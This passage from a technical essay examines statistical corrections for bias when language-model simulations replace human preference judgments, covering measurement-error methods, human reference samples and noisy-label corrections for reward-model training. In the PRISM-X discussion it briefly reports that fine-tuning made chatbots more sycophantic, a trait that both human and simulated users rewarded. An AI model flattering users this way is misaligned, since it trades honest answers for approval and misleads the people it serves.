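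The method assumes that the model's errors on two similar documents are unrelated. For this to hold, Canen and Enamorado treat a document's true value as the average rating the model would give it. The correction can then remove random variation in the ratings, but not mistakes that the model makes consistently, because these are included in the true value.

In their simulations with 20,000 documents, a true slope of −2 and a medium amount of noise, the instrument cut the typical error from 0.68 to 0.17. When the noise came from a mistake that affected all documents, it cut the error only from 1.01 to 0.92. With 5,000 documents and little noise, the correction made the estimate worse on average, because the random variation it added outweighed the bias it removed.

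They then reanalysed two published studies. The first covered 544,000 speeches in Germany's state parliaments and found that men received less applause when their topics and language were closer to those typical of women. The correction increased this effect by 38%, from −0.100 to −0.138. The paper's introduction describes increases of 50–100% for most types of reaction, but its table shows increases below 50% for eight of the eleven outcomes.

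The increases are also uneven. The original effect on all positive reactions (−0.107) was almost the same as the effect on applause, but it grew by only 15%. Noise in the measure of language should have weakened both effects by about the same proportion, so some of the change may come from chance differences between the speeches used in the original and corrected analyses.

The second study examined whether Chinese firms facing more political risk spent more on poverty relief after a government campaign began in 2015. It measured risk as the share of investors' questions to a firm that were about politics. The correction raised the estimated effect from 0.016 to 0.021 but more than doubled the standard error, to 0.007, so the two estimates are easily compatible.

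The researchers didn't have the original text of the questions, so they matched firms by how often different political topics came up. Those frequencies depend on the same question classifications as the risk measure, so matching on them could pair firms with similar errors, which would make the correction too small.

### When the simulated judgment is the outcome

These methods all correct for noise in a predictor. When a developer regresses simulated judgments on age, the noise is in the outcome instead, so an instrument has nothing to correct in a linear slope. A second set of judgments only makes the estimated gap between age groups more precise.

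An instrument doesn't remove errors that differ between groups either. Suppose the developer has a second record of each annotator's age, Z, with a few random mistakes, and uses it as an instrument for A. The estimated slope is

Cov(Z, Ŷ) / Cov(Z, A) = β + Cov(Z, e) / Cov(Z, A)

The random mistakes in Z shrink the top and bottom of the last fraction equally, so it equals Cov(A, e) / Var(A), the same bias as before. If the model has exaggerated a 20-point gap to 30 points, the estimate is still 30.

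Yes-or-no choices offer a way around this, at least in principle. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) uses three or more imperfect labels for each case to work out how often each labeller is wrong. Three models judging the same person can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. These match the seven unknowns: the share of people who really prefer response A, and two error rates for each model. Two models would provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

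Once the error rates are known, the analyst can convert each label (1 for response A, 0 for the other) into a value that is correct on average:

converted label = (label − α₀) / (1 − α₀ − α₁)

With 15% of choices flipped in each direction, the 57% recorded support among older annotators becomes (0.57 − 0.15)/0.7 = 0.60, the true level of support. The full method combines the converted labels from several models so that small mistakes in the estimated error rates mostly cancel.

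The analyst can estimate the error rates separately for each age group, so the rates don't have to be equal. In the earlier example, the model's error rates differed between older and younger annotators, which widened the gap from 20 to 26 points. The method could bring it back to 20 without any human labels.

Among people with the same true preference, the models' errors must be unrelated to each other. Egami and Shin relax this assumption by letting the analyst account for observed causes of shared error, such as the difficulty of a text. Their method also includes a statistical test of the assumption for cases where more than three labels are available.

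Both safeguards can miss a stereotype that the models share. Suppose the human gap between older and younger people is 20 points, but three models start from the same stereotyped verdict about each person, which favours response A for 80% of older people and 20% of younger ones. Each model then flips 5% of its answers independently, so the recorded gap is 54 points. The method correctly removes the effect of the flips and returns a gap of 60 points, which reflects the shared stereotype instead of people's preferences. Adding a fourth model with the same stereotype wouldn't reveal the problem, because all the answers would still fit the method's assumptions.

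Instruments are more useful when the attribute is hard to measure. A short questionnaire about values might have a reliability of 0.8, which would reduce the slope of human preferences on the score to 80% of its true size. The slope of simulated judgments wouldn't shrink if the persona prompt contained the score, because the model responds to the recorded score, including its errors. Even a model that applied the true slope would therefore appear to exaggerate the link by 25%.

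Using a second questionnaire as an instrument for the first would restore the human slope and leave the simulated one unchanged. This kind of noise might explain a little of the exaggeration that Suchecki and Florès found in links to personal values, but not all of it, because values contributed about five times as much variance to Gemini's answers as to people's.

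## Correction with a sample of human judgments

Reliability adjustment, SIMEX and instrumental variables all rely on assumptions about a model's errors, such as that they are random or that two models' errors are unrelated. A developer can instead measure the errors by asking some real people to make the same judgments. The cases that both people and the model have judged form a human reference sample, which shows whether the model has shrunk or exaggerated a link, so the same correction works in either case.

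### Measuring the error and subtracting it

As shown earlier, the slope of simulated judgments on age equals the human slope plus the slope of the model's error on age. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, use the reference sample to estimate that second part:

1. Regress the simulated judgments on the attribute, using all the simulated data.
2. For each case in the reference sample, subtract the human judgment from the simulated one to get the error, and regress the errors on the attribute.
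3. Subtract the second slope from the first.

corrected slope = slope of Ŷ on A − slope of (Ŷ − Y) on A

(The paper's own formula has a plus sign, but its text describes a subtraction, which is what the derivation requires.)

Suppose the reference sample contains 100 older and 100 younger people, and the model flips 15% of their choices at random. In the human judgments, 60% of the older people and 40% of the younger people prefer response A. In the simulated judgments, the shares are 57% and 43%. The average error is −3 points in the older group and +3 in the younger, so the slope of the error is −6 points. Subtracting this slope from the simulated gap of 14 points gives the human gap of 20 points.

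The judge that relies on stereotypes picks response A for 80% of older people and 20% of younger ones, a gap of 60 points. Its errors average +20 points for older people and −20 for younger ones, a slope of 40. Subtracting this slope from the simulated gap gives a corrected gap of 20 points, whereas MC-SIMEX widened the gap to 86.

Real corrected estimates won't be exactly 20, because a sample of 200 people never matches the population perfectly. But they will be right on average, whatever kind of mistake the model makes.

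### How much the simulated judgments add

The developer could also ignore the model and compare the 100 older people's choices with the 100 younger people's. That gives an unbiased estimate too, so the simulated judgments are worth including only if they make the estimate more precise.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, give a formula for a group's average that shows when this happens. It combines N simulated judgments with n people in the reference sample:

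corrected average = w × average of Ŷ + average of (Y − wŶ) in the reference sample

The weight w runs from 0, which ignores the model, to 1, which uses its judgments fully. If the two samples are separate, the variance of the result is

w² × Var(Ŷ)/N + Var(Y − wŶ)/n

An estimate from the human answers alone has a variance of Var(Y)/n. The developer can easily generate enough simulated judgments (a large enough N) to make the first term negligible. The correction then helps if Y − wŶ has a lower variance than Y, which requires the model to predict how individuals differ from others in their group.

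With the best choice of w, the variance falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between human and simulated judgments within a group. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce the number of human judgments needed for a given precision by 64%, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it by 25%. At 0.20, roughly the figure for the digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study, the reduction is 4%.

The table applies this to four judges from earlier sections, assuming 100 people per age group in the reference sample and unlimited simulated judgments. The human answers alone would give a standard error of 6.9 points.

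| Judge | Simulated gap | Slope of the error | Corrected gap | Standard error, w = 1 | Standard error, best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of choices at random | 14 | −6 | 20 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Flips 5% of one kind of choice and 15% of the other, swapped between groups | 26 | 6 | 20 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Knows only age, draws answers in 80/20 proportions | 60 | 40 | 20 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| Always gives the age group's most common answer | 100 | 80 | 20 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

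The last two judges don't improve the estimate. When every older person gets one simulated answer and every younger person gets another, the subtraction cancels those answers and leaves only the human gap in the reference sample. Drawing answers at random makes the estimate noisier at full weight, because the draws contain no information about individuals. A persona prompt that contains only the annotator's age therefore can't improve on the reference sample, however many simulated judgments the developer collects.

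Simulated ratings can also help when annotators rate different texts, because almost everyone gives a rude email a low score for politeness. In Hu and Collier's sample, GPT-4's politeness ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings even without a persona, which would reduce the number of human ratings needed by about a third. But if several annotators rate each text, a regression with a separate baseline for each text gets much of the same benefit without simulated ratings.

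### Related methods and their assumptions

The formula with w is a version of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its basic form assumes that the reference sample is a random selection from the same population as the rest of the data.

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues also published in 2023, allows some people to have a higher chance of selection than others. The analyst must know each person's chance, and nobody's can be zero. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write the corrected value for one case as

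Ỹ = g + (S/π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the predicted judgment, π is the chance of selection, and S is 1 for people in the reference sample and 0 for everyone else. People outside the sample keep their predicted value. Suppose someone with a 10% chance of selection had a predicted value of 0.7 and actually chose response A. Their corrected value is 0.7 + (1 − 0.7)/0.1, or 3.7. No single choice could have that value, but this person represents ten people, so the group's average comes out right. The analyst then regresses the corrected values on age.

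The prediction g can be the language model's own answer, but design-based supervised learning usually trains a small statistical model on the reference sample to predict the human judgment from the simulated one and the attributes. It predicts each part of the data with a model trained on the other parts, a technique called cross-fitting, so that people's own answers don't influence their predictions.

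Epidemiologists use a reference sample differently in regression calibration. They might have short diet questionnaires from everyone in a study and detailed food records from a few participants. They use the data from those few to fit a model that predicts the food-record measure from the questionnaire answers, then replace everyone's answers with the model's predictions.

Replacing recorded values with calibrated estimates works well when the mismeasured variable is a predictor, but it can weaken the link further when the variable is an outcome. Suppose a developer calibrates the judge that flips 15% of choices, without using age. The the probability of truly preferring response A is 85% for people recorded as preferring it and 15% for the others. Replacing the recorded choices with these probabilities shrinks the simulated gap from 14 points to 9.8. For the 80/20 judge, the probabilities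 are 56% and 44%, and the gap falls from 60 points to 7. Including age in the calibration brings both gaps back to 20 points.

Regression calibration also assumes that the relationship between human and simulated judgments is the same in the reference sample as in the main data. If the reference cases come from another source, such as an older study or a different set of prompts, the subtraction method similarly assumes that errors in the simulated judgments follow the same pattern in both. Selecting the reference cases at random from the cases under study satisfies both assumptions.

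Correcting a gap with an error estimate from other prompts can give a badly wrong result. The judge that always gives each group's most common answer exaggerates the gap by 80 points when 60% of one age group and 40% of the other prefer a response, but shows no gap when the shares are 80% and 60%. A developer who used the 80-point error from the first case to correct the second would get a gap of 0 − 80 = −80 points, when the human gap is +20.

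### Results for labelled texts

Most tests of these methods use models that label texts. Ludwig and colleagues took 10,000 bills from the US Congress that trained annotators had sorted by policy area, and estimated how a bill's topic relates to characteristics of its sponsor, such as party. Four GPT models labelled the bills under various prompts. For each combination of model, prompt, topic and sponsor characteristic, the researchers repeatedly drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for 250 of them.

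Most uncorrected estimates had substantial bias, while the corrected ones had almost none, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true slope about 95% of the time. On average, the corrected estimates were also closer to the true slope than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with only 125 labels. Ludwig and colleagues point out that correction also gives researchers less reason to try prompts until one produces the result they want, because the corrected estimates from all prompts approximate the same value, the one human labels would give.

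Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) are much less enthusiastic in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a false positive whenever a test was significant with the model's labels but not with the full set of human labels.

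Without correction, 30–38% of tests gave false positives, even when the researchers replaced some of the model's labels with human ones. Using 100 human labels and no model brought the rate down to around 10%. In confidence-driven inference, people label the texts the model is most likely to get wrong, and the analysis then adjusts for that selection. This reduced the false positive rate to the expected 5%, but the corrected analyses also missed real effects much more often than the uncorrected ones, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone led to the fewest wrong conclusions overall.

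The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Ludwig and colleagues measured how far estimates were from the truth, while Baumann and colleagues counted conclusions about statistical significance. An estimate that is right on average but imprecise does poorly on the significance measure because it often misses effects that the full data would detect. Baumann and colleagues also included tasks in which the human labels covered up to 70% of the texts, leaving little for a model to add. They also removed texts on which annotators disagreed. This makes sense for finding a correct label, but it would discard the most informative cases in a study of how groups' preferences differ.

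Wang and Li's experiments show that correction reduces bias but adds noise. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B assign a probability to each possible label for news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. Their regressions linked the labels to facts about the texts, such as a news outlet's political leaning. The table shows the typical error of the slopes, in percentage points, when the analysis kept Qwen's probabilities. "Direct" correction uses the probabilities as predictions, and "learned" correction first trains a small model on the human labels.

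| Texts | Human judgments | Uncorrected | Direct correction | Learned correction | Human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 500 | 16.8 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 12.4 |
| Online comments | 300 comments | 3.8 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Protest reports | 450 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.2 |

For the comments and protest reports, Qwen's uncorrected output gave the smallest error because its bias was smaller than the noise that correction added. For the news sentences, it gave by far the largest error. A researcher can't tell which case applies without human labels, and collecting more of them reduces the noise in the corrected estimates but not the bias in the uncorrected ones.

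The study mainly compared keeping the probabilities with keeping only the most likely label. Keeping the probabilities gave a smaller error in only five of nine comparisons without correction, but in all nine with it. In the corrected comparisons, it reduced the error by 3–21% with the direct method and 0.6–4% with the learned one. On the news sentences, this was equivalent to saving 6–12% of the human judgments. This modest gain requires no extra work if the developer has already asked for probabilities. On the online comments, direct correction still did worse than human labels alone for two of the three models.

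### Results for simulated people

Simulated people are harder to use than labelled texts because the model's answers agree only weakly with individuals' answers. Krsteski and colleagues simulated answers to a survey of what Americans ate the previous day and to two opinion questions, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. They used four small or inexpensive models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. In some simulations, they prompted the model with either the person's demographics or a description of their past answers. In others, they used models fine-tuned on earlier survey data.

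The simulated averages were wrong by 35–86%, depending on the method. (The paper's abstract gives 24–86%, but the 24% belongs to a baseline without a language model.) Correction with 100 human answers and the best value of w reduced the error to 2.8–5.4%.

Most of the accuracy comes from the 100 people's answers. The average weight on the simulated answers was 0.05 to 0.3, and including them was equivalent to having 1–14% more human answers. A 14% gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between human and simulated answers, and a 1% gain to about 0.1. At full weight, the errors were 7–19%, and the estimates were less precise than those from the human answers alone. Full correction is unbiased in theory, so these errors probably came mostly from chance differences among the 100 people. Choosing the weight w from a small sample also adds some error, so a gain isn't guaranteed when the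 correlation is low.

Krsteski and colleagues also tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning the model and correcting its output. The error was lowest with 200 answers for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Splits that used at least 600 for fine-tuning had an average error of 3.0%, compared with 1.2% for those that used 200 or fewer. The same answers can't serve both purposes, because a model looks more accurate on answers it has trained on, which would make the correction too small.

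These figures are for averages across the whole population, and correcting an average doesn't correct the link between an attribute and a preference. When the researchers shifted the simulated diets to match the corrected overall average, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. Shifting every answer by the same amount doesn't change the gap between men and women. To correct the gap, the analyst has to estimate the model's error separately for each group.

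*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) studies whether calibration can help with experiments that randomly show people one of two versions of something, such as a headline. Calibration here means learning the relationship between human and simulated responses from earlier data, then applying it to new simulated experiments.

This works as long as the relationship is the same in the new experiment and the simulated response captures every way in which the change affects people. If the same method were applied to age, the second condition would mean that knowing someone's age would not help predict their preference once the simulated judgment is known. Even the judge that flips 15% of choices at random doesn't meet this condition. Among the people it records as preferring response A, 89% of the older ones really do, compared with 79% of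 the younger ones.

Random variation between a model's answers also weakens the calibrated result. Under simplifying assumptions, Persson and colleagues show that

calibrated effect = true effect × V / (V + σ²/K)

Here V is the variance of the model's average answers across people with the same background characteristics, σ² is the variance of its repeated answers to one prompt, and K is the number of answers averaged. If V and σ² are equal, using a single answer recovers half the effect and averaging ten recovers 91%. In a deliberately noisy simulation with a true effect of 0.30, the estimate was 0.02 with one answer and 0.28 with 200.

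The researchers tried the method on headlines from Upworthy, a website that tested thousands of headlines on its visitors between 2013 and 2015. In 417 tests, a headline phrased as a question was compared with one that wasn't. Questions lowered the share of visitors who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's click-rate predictions, ten for each headline, showed a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the human effect.

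Linear calibration raised this to 48%, and two more flexible methods raised it to 62% and 68%. The abstract says flexible calibration "closes the gap". The remaining difference is small enough to be chance, but recovering two-thirds isn't strong evidence that the correction works fully.

Persson and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the uncorrected predictions to noise. But random noise in an outcome averages out in a simple difference between headlines, so the model more likely underestimated the effect. The result also concerns a property of headlines rather than people, and the prompt described a typical Upworthy reader, so the study can't show whether calibration would recover differences between older and younger readers.

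### Enough people in every group

To estimate a link between an attribute and a preference, the developer needs enough people in each group, and the smallest group usually limits the precision. The figures of 100 to 250 human judgments in these studies can therefore be a misleading guide to the sample needed.

Suppose one group makes up 10% of annotators and the developer draws 250 people at random. Only about 25 will belong to the group, and the 95% confidence interval for a 20-point gap will extend roughly 20 points on either side. Choosing 125 people from the group and 125 from outside it narrows the interval to about 12 points on either side. Design-based supervised learning can handle this oversampling because the developer knows everyone's chance of selection.

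The gaps that Ali and colleagues found were smaller, roughly 5 to 13 points. When people choose between two responses, reliably detecting a 13-point gap takes more than 200 people per group, and a 5-point gap takes about 1,500. Using twins whose answers correlate with people's at 0.20 would reduce the 1,500 by only about 60. The developer would need samples of this size for each pair of responses whose individual gap matters. Combining answers across many pairs requires fewer people but corrects only the average gap.

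Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, gives a reason to plan the selection even more carefully. He had a small language model label 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not, then estimated the difference in pay between the two groups. The estimated difference was about 9% before correction and about 15% after.

The usual check, reading only the adverts the model labelled as remote, would not have revealed the problem because those labels were nearly always right. But the model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those jobs paid about 8% more than similar ones it labelled correctly. The missed jobs tended to have long adverts that mentioned remote work only once. When Farahat kept the number of missed jobs the same but chose them at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared.

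His solution is to divide the adverts into cells according to how likely the model is to label them as remote. Readers who can't see the salary then check some adverts in every cell, including ones the model labelled as not remote. He adds the average error in each cell to the model's figures for that cell. The missed jobs make up about 7% of all adverts, so a simple random check of 250 would find around 18, and Farahat's claim that it would find almost none seems too strong. Eighteen is enough to reveal the problem, though too few to correct it cell by cell.

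In his study, the mislabelled variable is a predictor. The same situation arises if a developer uses a model to infer annotators' politics from their writing, because the conservatives it misses may have different preferences from the ones it identifies. When the simulated judgment is the outcome, the developer could group people by both age group and simulated choice, and have some people in every group answer for themselves without seeing the model's answer.

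Whether collecting human judgments is worth the cost depends on how the developer will use the result. Persson and colleagues suggest choosing the size of a human pilot study to minimise the sum of its cost and the expected loss from a wrong decision. The expected loss is the number of users affected, times the loss per user, times the chance of being wrong. A larger pilot makes sense when a wrong decision would cause a large loss or when the new experiment is unlike those used for calibration.

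### Unrepresentative or noisy human answers

Knowing people's chances of selection doesn't help if many of them refuse to take part. Suppose 60% of older people and 40% of younger people prefer response A, but 70% of the older people who agree to join the reference sample prefer it. If the younger participants are typical of their group, the human answers alone would show a gap of 30 points instead of 20.

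The effect of this mistake on the corrected estimate depends on the model. The judge that flips 15% of choices at random would put support among these unusual older people at 64%, because its choices partly follow their real preferences. Its error is −6 points for them and still +3 for younger people, so the corrected gap is 14 + 9, or 23 points. The judge that uses only age and answers in 80/20 proportions has no information that these people are unusual, so its corrected gap is 30 points, the same as the human answers alone. A model that predicts individuals well can make up for some of the bias in who takes part, provided the simulated data cover a representative set of people.

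Random noise in human ratings only makes the corrected gap less precise, but when people choose between two responses, accidental choices shrink it. The method restores the link between annotators' attributes and their recorded answers rather than their settled preferences.

The reference labels used for correction are sometimes wrong. Farahat first compared the model's labels with a field in which employers had stated whether the job was remote. Of the adverts that the model seemed to have wrongly labelled as remote, 86% did describe remote jobs in their text, so the employer's field was wrong. Wang and Li point out that correction can't remove errors in the reference labels.

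For preferences, a single expert or majority label for each text would be a particularly bad reference. It would assign the same "correct" answer to older and younger people who judged the same text, so the human gap would be zero by construction. The correction would then remove the whole simulated gap, including any real part. To avoid this, the developer has to collect reference judgments from both groups and keep each person's answer separate.

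## Training reward models on simulated preferences

Correcting an estimate doesn't change the data used to train a reward model. Suppose a developer measures the errors of the judge that answers in 80/20 proportions and subtracts them to recover the human gap of 20 points. The dataset still records 80% of older annotators and 20% of younger ones as preferring response A, and a reward model trained on it will learn from those choices. Reversing a random quarter of the majority's choices in each age group would restore the human percentages, but only for this pair of responses, and training a reward model requires the right percentages for thousands of pairs.

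Reliability adjustment, SIMEX and instrumental variables change only estimates. To improve a reward model, the developer has to change the labels, the weight each label gets in training, or the simulator that produces the labels.

### Flipped choices and reward differences

Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which converts reward differences into choice probabilities, a difference of 2 means that 88% of people prefer the better response. If the simulator flips 15% of choices at random, the recorded share preferring that response falls to 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.88, or 77%, and a reward model trained on these choices learns a difference of about 1.19.

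The shrinkage is uneven, so multiplying all the rewards by a constant can't undo it. A difference of 0.41 falls by 30%, to 0.28, while a difference of 4 falls by 59%, to 1.64. The learned difference can't exceed 1.73, however much better one response is, because at least 15% of the recorded choices will favour the other response.

Random label flips don't change which response scores higher, so a test that checks only the ranking may not detect them. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that as researchers flipped more labels, reward models' accuracy held up to a point, while their confidence fell. But the difference between the two scores determines how strongly training pushes the chatbot towards the better response. With a typical penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour, a difference of 2 might multiply the odds of the better response by 7.4, and a difference of 1.19 by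 3.3.

If a simulator's error rate differs between groups, a reward model can learn a group difference that doesn't exist. Suppose 88% of both older and younger people prefer response A, but the simulator flips 5% of older people's choices and 25% of younger people's. Reward models trained separately on each group would score A above the alternative by 1.68 for older people and 0.80 for younger people, as if younger people's preference were about half as strong.

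Converting a simulator's ratings to comparisons removes one kind of group-dependent error. Liu and colleagues explain that comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. If a simulator rates every response five points too high when simulating older people, the error therefore cancels. An error that favours one type of response, such as overrating formal replies when simulating older people, remains.

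### Correcting for a known flip rate

An early remedy, conservative DPO (2023), adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO) by treating each label as probably right but possibly reversed. This makes the model less confident, which limits the harm from wrong labels but doesn't restore the original reward difference. In the example above, it would shrink the difference further, from 1.19 to 0.78.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed label's contribution instead of adding it. Training minimises a loss, a number that is high when the model disagrees with a label. If ε is the flip rate, their version is

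corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss that the unflipped labels would have given, so with enough data the model learns the true difference of 2. The same formula works for reward models. The correction adds noise, so at a flip rate of ε the method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which is twice as many at 15% and 25 times as many at 40%.

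Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by training a small model to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the preferences. The average positivity score was 0.99 with the correction, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. When they trained a separate reward model first, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

These were random flips at one known rate, as the method assumes. The next table applies the method to the example with flip rates of 5% for older people and 25% for younger people.

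| Choices used for training | Reward difference, older | Reward difference, younger | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Simulated, uncorrected | 1.68 | 0.80 | 1.19 |
| Simulated, corrected with the average rate of 15% | 4.56 | 1.22 | 2.00 |
| Simulated, corrected with each group's own rate | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Using the average rate gives exactly the right answer for the groups combined but nearly quadruples the false difference between them. A developer who checked only the overall reward model would think the correction had worked.

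Corrections that use group-specific error rates already exist for classification. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) designed losses for classifiers whose training labels have error rates that vary with both the true label and the person's group. They also showed that forcing a classifier to treat groups equally while ignoring these differences in error can make it less accurate and less fair. For preferences, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lets the rate of flipped labels differ by direction but not by group.

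With two age groups, combining the two ideas would require estimating four rates. Estimating a rate of 15% to within 5 percentage points takes about 200 human judgments, so four rates would take about 800, and more if the rates also vary by topic. Even these estimates wouldn't fix the 80/20 judge if it knows only the annotator's age.

### Looking for the wrong labels

Newer methods estimate the probability of a flipped label separately for each comparison. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) predict this probability from the responses' length, how predictable the text is to the model and how far apart the rewards are. If the estimate exceeds 50%, training treats the label as reversed.

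These features describe the responses rather than the annotator. A developer could add the annotator's age, but it would be hard to tell errors from preferences using the simulated choices alone. If 69% of simulated younger people prefer response A, the true figure could be 88%, with the simulator flipping a quarter of the choices, or it could be 69%, with the simulator flipping none. Human judgments from younger people would show which is correct.

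*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight between 1 (trust the label) and 0 (reverse it), with 0.5 meaning the label is ignored. Most labels keep a weight of 1, and the method lowers the weight only when the model being trained contradicts the label strongly enough. The resulting chatbot's win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%.

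They also prove a limit on how well any such method can detect flipped labels when each comparison has only one label. If a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible guess about whether it was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), even when the true reward difference d is known. This error rate is 12% for a difference of 2 but 40% for the older annotators in the running example, who prefer response A by 60% to 40%. Flipped labels are therefore hardest to find on the contested questions where groups are likely to disagree.

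In practice, detection of flipped labels is moderately good at best. When researchers flipped 20% of labels at random, the method in *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimated an average flip probability of 47% for the flipped comparisons and 20% for the others.

A bigger risk is that these methods treat a minority's real preferences as errors. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained reward models on human PRISM ratings from seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and Israel. They gave a participant's choice less weight the more strongly a general reward model favoured the other response. Average accuracy fell from 62% to 61% on all of a country's preferences, but from 27% to 18% on those that set the country apart. Oh and colleagues consider some loss acceptable, because strong disagreement may reflect mistakes or extreme views as well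 as culture. But the loss is serious for a developer who wants to preserve the link between country and preference.

Other methods weight annotators instead of comparisons. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of 227 human annotators and reduces the influence of the least reliable. Applied to personas, this method might give more weight to those that follow a stereotype built into the model, since they would agree with one another and look reliable.

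### Adding human labels during training

The subtraction used to correct a slope can also be applied to training. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on a few comparisons labelled by people and many labelled only by an AI. At each step, it calculates how the human labels would adjust the model and how the AI's labels for the same comparisons would adjust it. The difference between the two adjustments is an estimate of the AI's bias, which the method uses to correct the adjustment from the much larger AI-labelled set without changing any individual label.

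Removing all the bias makes training noisy when human labels are scarce, so the method removes only a fraction a of it. With unlimited AI labels, the best fraction is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here B is the size of the AI's bias, n is the number of human labels used at each step, and S measures the noise that the AI's labels can't remove. If B² is 1 and S is 10, the method removes 80% of the bias with 40 human labels per step but only 29% with four. A developer who trained a separate reward model for each group could therefore leave the most stereotyping in the models for groups with the fewest human labels.

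Frankel and colleagues tested the method with AI labellers whose mistakes mostly involved features such as length and formatting. People had labelled 5% of the comparisons. The table shows how often the trained reward model agreed with human choices on new comparisons.

| AI's agreement with people | Human labels only | Human and AI labels pooled | All bias removed | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
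| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% (chance) | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Simply pooling the labels was worse than discarding the AI's labels once its agreement with people fell to 66%. The gains from ABC-Align call for some caution, because even an AI labeller that was right no more often than chance appeared to improve accuracy by five points. Its labels held no useful information about preferences, so some of the benefit must have another source, such as less overfitting to the human labels. The test also measures overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the method corrects differences between groups.

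### Returning PRISM participants and their simulated counterparts

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested both personalised training and simulated users against real people. In September 2025, 530 participants from 52 countries returned two years after contributing to the PRISM dataset. Each compared four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- the standard Llama 3.1 8B model
- the same model fine-tuned on all PRISM participants' preferences
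- a personalised version, which also learned a short code for each participant from their own ratings
- a Llama model prompted with the participant's demographics, in some cases with a summary of their preferences

Participants talked to all four models on up to four topics, then ranked and rated them. After the first reply, they chose the personalised model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the standard one 22.0% and the prompted one 17.7%. On a 100-point scale, the personalised model scored 5.8 points above the standard one but only 1.5 points above the pooled one. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on a varied group of people rather than from adapting to the individual.

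Some of the personalised model's advantage over the standard one also came from its longer replies, which participants tended to prefer, but the advantage remained significant after adjustment for length. Fine-tuning made the chatbots more sycophantic, a trait that both human and simulated users rewarded.

GPT-4o simulated each participant using their demographics and their own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave. In one version it ranked the participant's actual conversations, and in the other it held its own conversations before ranking. The table's last column is calculated from the reported rank correlations.

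| Source of the ranking | Same favourite as the participant | Pairs of chatbots in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own ratings | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4o, participant's conversations | 40% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, its own conversations | 32% | 56% |
| Random | 25% | 50% |

The overall results looked much better. The chatbots' estimated popularity among simulated users correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with their popularity among people, though a high correlation is easier to achieve with only four chatbots. GPT-4o ranked the chatbots in the same order as people did after its own conversations, but swapped the top two when it ranked the participants' conversations.

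Position bias helps explain the contrast. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the chatbot listed first as the best 45% of the time and the one listed last 7%. People ranked the chatbot in each position as the best between 23% and 29% of the time. Because Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, the bias largely cancels out in the overall results, but it still produces wrong labels for individuals.

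If a reward model were trained on GPT-4o's rankings of the participants' conversations, 39% of its training comparisons would contradict the participants' own rankings. If those contradictions were all random flips, the model would need about 21 times as many comparisons as it would with the participants' own rankings. Some are not random, so more data would not correct all the errors they cause.

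The simulated users also chose different topics than people did. They favoured general policy questions, such as remote work and universal basic income. Some topics that only people raised, including abortion and immigration, were politically sensitive. A developer who lets simulated users write the prompts may therefore collect too few comparisons on the subjects where groups disagree most for a reward model to learn those differences.

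GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues describe their simulation as relatively naive. They compared rankings of chatbots rather than gaps between groups, so the results don't show whether GPT-4o exaggerated the role of age or politics.

### When the simulator also supplies the test

Much research on personalised training uses simulated users throughout. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared components:

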